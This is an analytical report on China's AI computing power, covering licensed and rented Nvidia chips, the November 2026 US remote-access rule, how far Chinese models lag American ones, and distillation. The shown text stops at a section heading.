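Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The forecast excludes chips rented abroad. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit computing power of an H100 (2,500 versus 989 teraflops), so the forecast equals roughly 810,000 H100e.

| Source | Share of forecast | Forecast, H100e | Outcome, H100e |
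|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 60% | 485,000 | about 80,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 25% | 200,000 | 500,000–880,000 expected |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | 15% | 120,000 | Unknown |

Grunewald's forecast for the H200 was about six times too high. If the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, though, Grunewald overestimated only how many Beijing would admit, not how many Nvidia would make available. The forecast for Huawei was too low, according to Epoch AI's figures. Grunewald expected scarce HBM to limit Huawei's production, but half of the 2026 Ascends are 950PRs, which don't need it. The total will probably still fall within the forecast range, but with Huawei supplying more than Nvidia instead of the reverse. For training, that is worse for Chinese developers than the total suggests, because Ascends usually achieve a smaller share of their peak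 rate than Nvidia chips do.

In McGuire's much larger scenario, Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. McGuire argued that the first three million would give China more AI computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Splitting those three million equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would have given each company 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest operating when McGuire wrote.

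Actual sales were less than 3% of that, and would have been under a quarter even with the whole Hong Kong stockpile. McGuire's comparison with Chinese production still looks sound. Three million H200s count as three million H100e, which is over three times Huawei's expected output for 2026 and about three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. By the same measure, the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would alone exceed Huawei's strictly domestic output for 2026.

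## How much Nvidia computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Chinese companies rent AI chips equivalent to roughly 1 million Nvidia H100s in data centres outside China, though the true figure could be between 0.6 and 1.8 million. That is about a quarter of the AI computing power they can use, and a larger share of what they can use for big training runs. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could cut off much of this rented computing power within months.

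### How a company trains on chips it can't import

A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia chips and installs them in a data centre there. A Chinese developer then uses the chips without bringing them into China. It sends its training data and code to the data centre over the network, starts the run remotely and downloads the finished weights.

The chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so network delays between Malaysia and China hardly matter unless a developer tries to split one run between the two countries. Developers can send the training data in advance. At four bytes per token, the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan used for LongCat-2.0 amount to 140 TB, which would take about 31 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. ChinaTalk argues that network delays probably rule out large-scale training on these chips. A reader's comment on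 the article disputes this on similar grounds, and suggests that rules against sending Chinese user data abroad are a bigger barrier.

This kind of rental was legal until November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than any they could legally import. There was also no cap on how many chips a customer could use, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

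### Who rents, and from whom

The largest known projects are in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk lists a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance, and calls its size the biggest variable in the estimate. ByteDance also gets Nvidia chips through Aolani Cloud, and Tencent and Alibaba have projects in the region too.

More is publicly known about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of one of the largest smuggling allegations. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites are as powerful on average as the missing ones, they equal about 190,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of the estimated total for all rented chips.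 If one customer rented them all in one connected cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 88 days at 35% utilisation.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is $88,000 for each of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed is known to have imported, more than twice the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs, so the deals probably included whole servers, or chips that Megaspeed had not yet received.

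At least one Chinese customer, Alibaba, may have done more than rent computing power. Singapore business records show that one of its subsidiaries provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about where Megaspeed's servers were going, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China.

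There is much less evidence about which models Chinese companies trained abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. This suggests that Moonshot trained or ran K3 at least partly on rented chips, but doesn't indicate how many. After the new rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would probably affect the training timelines for the next versions of the company's models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on foreign chips, but they may have been in China.

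### Where the estimate of one million comes from

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies were renting 1.03 million H100e of Nvidia computing power abroad in spring 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk learned nothing when it asked the four largest American ones. Instead, it estimated a range for each known project in Southeast Asia and used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, and repeated the calculation many times with different values.

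IFP reached a similar figure in October. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on that study, says IFP estimated rented computing power at 1 million H100e in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The agreement adds only a little confidence, because both organisations have to work from much the same press reports.

At $2 an hour per H100e, renting a million of them would cost about $18 billion a year, which the largest Chinese companies could plausibly afford between them. Alibaba alone had capital expenditure of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

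These estimates leave out the computing power that foreign companies use to run Chinese models for their own customers. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American cloud company can offer DeepSeek's models without renting anything to DeepSeek. Chinese developers can therefore gain users abroad without providing the chips to serve them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread in this way.

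### The rule of November 2026

Pressure to restrict rentals had been growing. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over cloud access to restricted technology, but the Senate has yet to act. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. BIS released its rule days after Huang resigned.

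Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the fullest account of the rule. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It does not regulate the rental itself. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese, and the same restrictions apply to customers from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

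"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, this is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

In 100 days at 35% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 0.5% of the computation used to train Grok 4. A Chinese company could use that many chips to run experiments or adapt an existing model, but not to train a frontier model from scratch.

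The rule adds together the capacity of buildings that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them. A change of use can also require a licence, such as when an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final users are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption matters because American cloud companies own many of the data centres there, but the threshold for Chinese customers still applies to them.

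Press accounts differ on what the 90-day transition covers. Johnson says it covers pending and ongoing chip sales, but the provision that Morrison Foerster quotes concerns data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day grace period. A contract signed before November therefore gives a Chinese customer little lasting protection. Lau likewise told investors that everyone would have less advanced computing power "no matter when you actually started leasing."

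### Where the rule could fail

Chinese companies could hide their identity by renting through intermediaries. Suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, although they also have to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Huawei got its TSMC dies through a shell company, and a rental should be easier to disguise than a shipment because customs officers have nothing to inspect.

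A company could also rent from many small, unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. Replacing a million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 sites. These sites would be useless for a large training run but could be practical for inference, including the inference used in reinforcement learning.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have such systems, and the chips that run them can also train language models. An inspector would need detailed records of the jobs running in a data centre to tell which of the two the chips were used for.

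The rule is also weaker against data centres that already have their chips, because the threat of future export restrictions should deter operators that want Nvidia's next chips more than those content with what they have. Operators may also challenge the rule in court. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions would help an operator argue that they were. The Remote Access Security Act would give the restrictions a stronger legal basis if the Senate passed it.

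Finally, the US government can grant licences, and it is divided about how hard to press China. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS has to enforce it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. Trump left for Asia the day the rule was released, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects US policy to end up somewhere between strong enforcement and bargaining the controls away.

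### The first weeks

Chinese companies expected the restrictions. AsiaOne reported on 12 November that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure Nvidia capacity abroad, and that smaller AI developers were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia had already begun to limit such rentals. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company wanted its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

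After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told smaller cloud providers that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is stricter than the rule, which lets a data centre rent out about 760 H100s without a licence. A seller with more buyers than chips loses little by turning away a risky customer, so suppliers may enforce the restriction more thoroughly than BIS could by itself.

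Owners have since put thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are also looking for American customers. Yet B300 rental prices had fallen by only about 7% in a month. Other customers may be taking up much of the capacity, or most Chinese customers may still be using their chips until the February deadline.

Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, and Lau said it "sets everyone back in China." The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures. Executives who want Washington to relent have some reason to exaggerate the damage, but they also had reason not to alarm the investors they were speaking to.

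### Adding it all up

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article reached almost the same number by estimating the computing power needed to train and serve China's models. Another rough check is a Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If this figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for the chips inside China.

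Adding the chips that Huawei and other Chinese designers should make in 2026, and the licensed H200s, gives a rough total for the end of the year:

| Source | H100e | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.6 million |
| Foreign chips in mainland China | 1.2 million | 0.8–2.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| All | 4.1 million | 3.3–5.5 million |

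The range for the total is narrower than the three separate ranges added together because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they were, the total could be as low as 2.7 million or as high as 6.5 million. The central figure includes Ascend chips that Huawei delivers only in the last weeks of the year, but no chips smuggled in 2026, for which there is no estimate. IFP's total of 4.6 million H100e in October is somewhat higher than the central figure and well within the range.

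Even 4.1 million H100e, shared among many companies, is less than the 5 to 7 million that OpenAI alone may have by then.

Losing every rented chip would have these effects:

| | With rented chips | Without them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, from the table above | 4.1 million | 3.1 million | 24% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | 3.6 million | 22% |
| IFP's forecast for the end of 2027 | 8.8 million | 6.0 million | 32% |

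Losing the computing power they rent abroad would hurt Chinese developers' training more than these percentages suggest. Excluding H20s and similar chips, which are poor for training, mainland China has about 950,000 H100e of foreign chips, some of them old or scattered among many small buyers. So roughly half of the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies can use for training is abroad, including most of the new chips they can rent in large, professionally maintained clusters.

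Renting could have an even larger effect on growth. IFP's forecast implies that rented chips would provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that Chinese companies gain by the end of 2027. It also assumes that American-designed chips provide about 5.7 million H100e, or 65% of the 2027 total. Of these, 2.8 million would be rented abroad and 2.9 million would be in China, more than twice the present stock. Since Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, most of that increase would require smuggling or a change of policy.

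If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and imported no more, they would have about 4.3 million H100e at the end of 2027, made up of 1.2 million from foreign chips already in China and, on IFP's forecast, about 3.1 million from Chinese-designed chips. That would be slightly below IFP's figure for October 2026. Some leakage is likely, though, and the rule may add to it, because operators who have lost their Chinese customers now have B300s to sell, and smugglers in China will pay far more for them than other buyers.

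## Do Chinese models lag as a shortage of computing power would predict?

Chinese companies together probably have less AI computing power than OpenAI alone, even counting the chips they rent abroad. In the more careful tests of 2026, the best Chinese models were only four to eight months behind the best American ones. A tenfold shortage of computing power should produce roughly that lag if Chinese developers learn quickly from American work. The lag is weak evidence about chips made without EUV, because developers trained most of the leading Chinese models at least partly on Nvidia chips.

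### Measuring the lag in months

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. Few models have results on all of them, so Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A good score counts for more on a benchmark where other strong models do badly. On the index's arbitrary scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

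At the end of 2025 the best American model on the index was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, about the highest Chinese score. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so the gap comes to

(154.0 − 145.3) / 14 × 12 ≈ 7.5 months.

The uncertainty in a single score is often four points or more, equivalent to over three months of progress. The gap also seems to have widened between July and December. Four leading Chinese models released in those months all scored about 145, while American models went from Grok 4's 147 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.

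The most recent estimate, from May 2026, compares open and closed models instead of Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so this is a fair guide to China's position. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The shorter lag suggests that American developers gained those 8 points unusually fast. The lag in months can therefore shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same.

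The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that model i solves task j with probability

p = σ(θi − δj)

where θi is the model's ability, δj is the task's difficulty, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, 400 points make the odds of solving a task ten times as high. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 are

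10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Benchmark | Content | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
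| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so developers can't easily train for them. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before it had the results. CAISI is an American government body, and outsiders can't check PortBench. But the gap is just as large on the hacking challenges, which are public.

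Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability higher, between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### Has the gap already closed?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, persuaded some observers that Chinese models lag less than previously thought. It ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis placed it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American models at the time. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think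 tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six- to eight-month lag, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. Both tests cover only hacking, so K3 may well be much closer to the frontier in ordinary office work or programming. American developers have also released newer models since July.

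Some analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. Stanford University's annual survey of AI found a gap of 2.7% in March.

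But a percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of the gap in time or ability when most models score close to 100%. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3%. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, averaged 97.4%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) itself warns that models are improving faster than the tests designed to measure them.

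Chinese experts disagree about the gap too. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, puts it at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, considers Chinese models comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. CAISI found a similar pattern, with near-equal scores in school mathematics and large gaps in long software tasks.

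### How ten times less computing power becomes a few months

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers can keep up with a rival that has ten times their computing power. This is a realistic gap for some Chinese companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, though Alibaba and ByteDance can afford to spend far more than those two.

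A follower's lag depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose the leader's computing power is R times the follower's and grows by a factor of g each year. Suppose also that better methods multiply what both can achieve with the same computing power by a factor of a each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln R / ln(g × a) years.

Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year. The yearly gain from better methods is harder to measure, so the threefold gain in the last column is an assumption:

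| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lag if methods stand still | Lag if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 20 times | 22 months | 13 months |

With improving methods, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power produces a ten-month lag, well inside the range Epoch AI has measured. Chinese developers would need to make up only a factor of two to reach the seven-month average. Doubling the leader's advantage adds about three months, so even large changes in chip supply can have a modest effect on the lag.

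Individual models depart widely from this rule. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a month later xAI released Grok 3, which used almost 90 times as much. Their ECI scores were nearly equal, at 139.3 and 138.7. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, so this comparison probably understates how much computing power matters. GPT-5 is a better comparison. It scored 150 with training that Epoch AI tentatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 three months later with a sixteenth as much. These FLOP figures exclude the experiments run to develop each model.

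### Inventing better methods

Chinese developers could make up for having fewer chips by finding better methods than their American rivals. DeepSeek has a good record of finding such methods. Its MLA technique reduces the memory a model needs for a long conversation, and its GRPO method reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of chips encourages such work. A developer with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

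But any method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in place, and Epoch AI thinks American developers probably benefit more, because finding out whether a method still works at large scale takes a lot of computing power. Some methods also save more computing power as training runs grow, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic typically earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed several of the field's most important advances, including modern language models built on the Transformer and the first reasoning models. That record is only suggestive, because both companies had a head start as well as more chips.

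### Copying American methods

Repeating a discovery usually takes fewer resources than making it, and ideas spread as researchers talk to one another and change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that training o1 took ten times as much compute as training R1.

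Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a developer who understood a new American method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. American developers can also learn from Chinese ones, who publish many of their methods and model weights.

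Copying still greatly affects the lag. The ten-month figure in the table assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately. If it learned each one six months late, its lag would rise to almost 13 months. If it stopped learning from the leader and found nothing to replace those methods, the lag would keep growing.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's ability without knowing how its maker produced it. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The answers reflect the stronger model's expensive training, so the weaker model can learn from them with much less computing power.

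DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on R1's answers:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

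The smaller models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability in mathematics but much less of its ability in science. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on the science test and a hundredfold or more on the mathematics test. The developer's choice of benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

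Across a wider range of abilities, the savings from distillation seem to be several-fold. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the training method, so sixfold is an upper bound on what it saved. Epoch AI also treats OpenAI's small "mini" models as distilled versions of OpenAI's large ones. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge.

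Developers don't need many answers from a model to distil it. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Even 100 billion tokens is only about 0.3% of the 35 trillion used to pretrain LongCat-2.0. So the answers can't replace pretraining, but they could be a large part of the data for the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason and use tools.

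Epoch AI also expects distillation to leave gaps. Reasoning models usually need reinforcement learning as well, so a follower still has to build a system for that training and supply the chips to run it. American companies can also keep their best models private.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold, and that all three routes together probably don't close it. By the calculation above, cutting the gap from tenfold to threefold would shorten the lag from ten months to five. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a larger gain from a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, and says its evidence is limited.

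### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The same month Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, from which a student model learns more than it does from final answers.

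If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 23 million of them would total 23 billion tokens, almost six times what it takes to distil R1. That is enough for the exchanges Anthropic counted to have made a real difference to a model like Kimi K3, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's evidence fits the second view better, since Chinese developers still need good methods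 and a lot of computing power even with a several-fold saving.

### What a steady lag can and can't reveal

The success of Chinese models doesn't by itself show that Chinese chips are strong, because some of those models relied on foreign hardware. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on foreign chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the strongest counterexample among the best-documented models, but its Ascend chips probably contained foreign memory. The measured lag therefore reflects a mixture of Chinese, imported, smuggled and rented chips, and it would presumably be longer with only domestic ones.

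A lag that stays near seven months also has more than one possible cause. If American and Chinese computing power grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant and so does the lag. Epoch AI weakly favours this explanation, though it finds that the gap in the size of training runs has grown somewhat. Distillation could also produce a steady lag, because a Chinese developer has to wait for an American model to appear before collecting its answers and training on them. More chips would then shorten the lag only a little. Selective benchmarks might also hide a widening gap, as the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's suggests.

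tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that developers build from domestic chips, talent and data, and those they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. They ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. Developers who rely on American models would soon have less to copy, while those with strong resources of their own could catch up. The lag alone can't distinguish between the two.

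Chinese developers say computing power limits them. DeepSeek has cited a shortage to explain its prices and service interruptions, but these statements mainly concern serving users and help justify higher prices. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and leading figure at Z.ai, went further in a remark Epoch AI quoted in April: "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening."

Tang had little commercial reason to say so, which makes the remark more credible. It also fits the results from the second half of 2025, when Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index barely moved. Results since then don't clearly show the gap widening further, and by June Tang's company had a model that CAISI placed six months behind. In October, Tang still named high-end chips among the areas where China has to catch up.

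In November 2026 the new US rule threatened Chinese developers' access to rented chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to copy through distillation. Z.ai missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story. Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

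Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. That would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. A developer that loses half its chips needs twice as long for the same work, so the forecast suggests that Moonshot does at least half its development on rented chips. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun to use its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Both companies should fall behind by similar amounts if safeguards against distillation are the main obstacle, but Moonshot should fall further behind than Z.ai if computing power matters more.

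## When could the shortage of computing power end?

On current projections, Chinese factories will still produce far less AI computing power than Nvidia in 2030. China is trying to get around the limits of those factories by stacking logic dies, building its own DUV scanners and building its own EUV machine. None of these efforts is likely to narrow the gap much before about 2030. Such a long delay could be decisive or could only add to China's costs, depending on when AI reaches the abilities that matter most.

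### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with HBM from Chinese factories alone. That is about eight times what Chinese HBM allows in 2026, but only about 1% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028. The result depends mainly on how fast CXMT expands and how much of its HBM Huawei gets:

| Year | CXMT wafers a month for HBM, year-end | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
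|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because other Chinese designers need HBM too. Epoch AI also assumes that logic dies and packaging keep up, so its projection is too high if they don't. But the projection leaves out chips with slower memory. If Huawei made 750,000 such chips in 2028, each twice as powerful as a 950PR, they would add about 760,000 H100e, though Huawei's total would still be less than 2% of Nvidia's.

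For 2030, Epoch AI gives a much rougher scenario. It supposes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM:

2,000,000 × 0.30 = 600,000 wafers a month,

or 18 times the level at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, equal to 12 to 18% of Nvidia's projected output two years earlier. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, the share would be 6 to 9%.

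Epoch AI calls the figure of 2 million wafers optimistic, and some other estimates of China's capacity are 1.4 million. If 30% of the 1.4 million went to HBM, Huawei's output would be about 8 to 13 million H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. Huawei has published no specifications for that chip, so Epoch AI guesses that it will have eight times the 950's arithmetic rate and 384 GB of HBM.

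SMIC would have to expand as well. At the yields and density assumed earlier for N+3, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month. The highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 is 60,000 wafers a month, some of which go to phone chips. Better yields and a denser process would reduce the number of wafers needed.

The comparison also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. If each chip had a terabyte instead of 256 GB, Nvidia's 2028 output would be only about 25 million H100e, and Huawei's 2030 output would be at least half of that. But Nvidia would be making hardly more computing power in 2028 than in 2026, which seems unlikely.

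The shortage could end before 2030 if the standard is having enough computing power to serve domestic users. Under the assumptions used at the start, serving 500 million heavy users of AI agents might take 2.3 million H100e, and the 2030 scenario provides several times that in a single year. None of these projections includes a date for parity.

### An earlier Ascend 960

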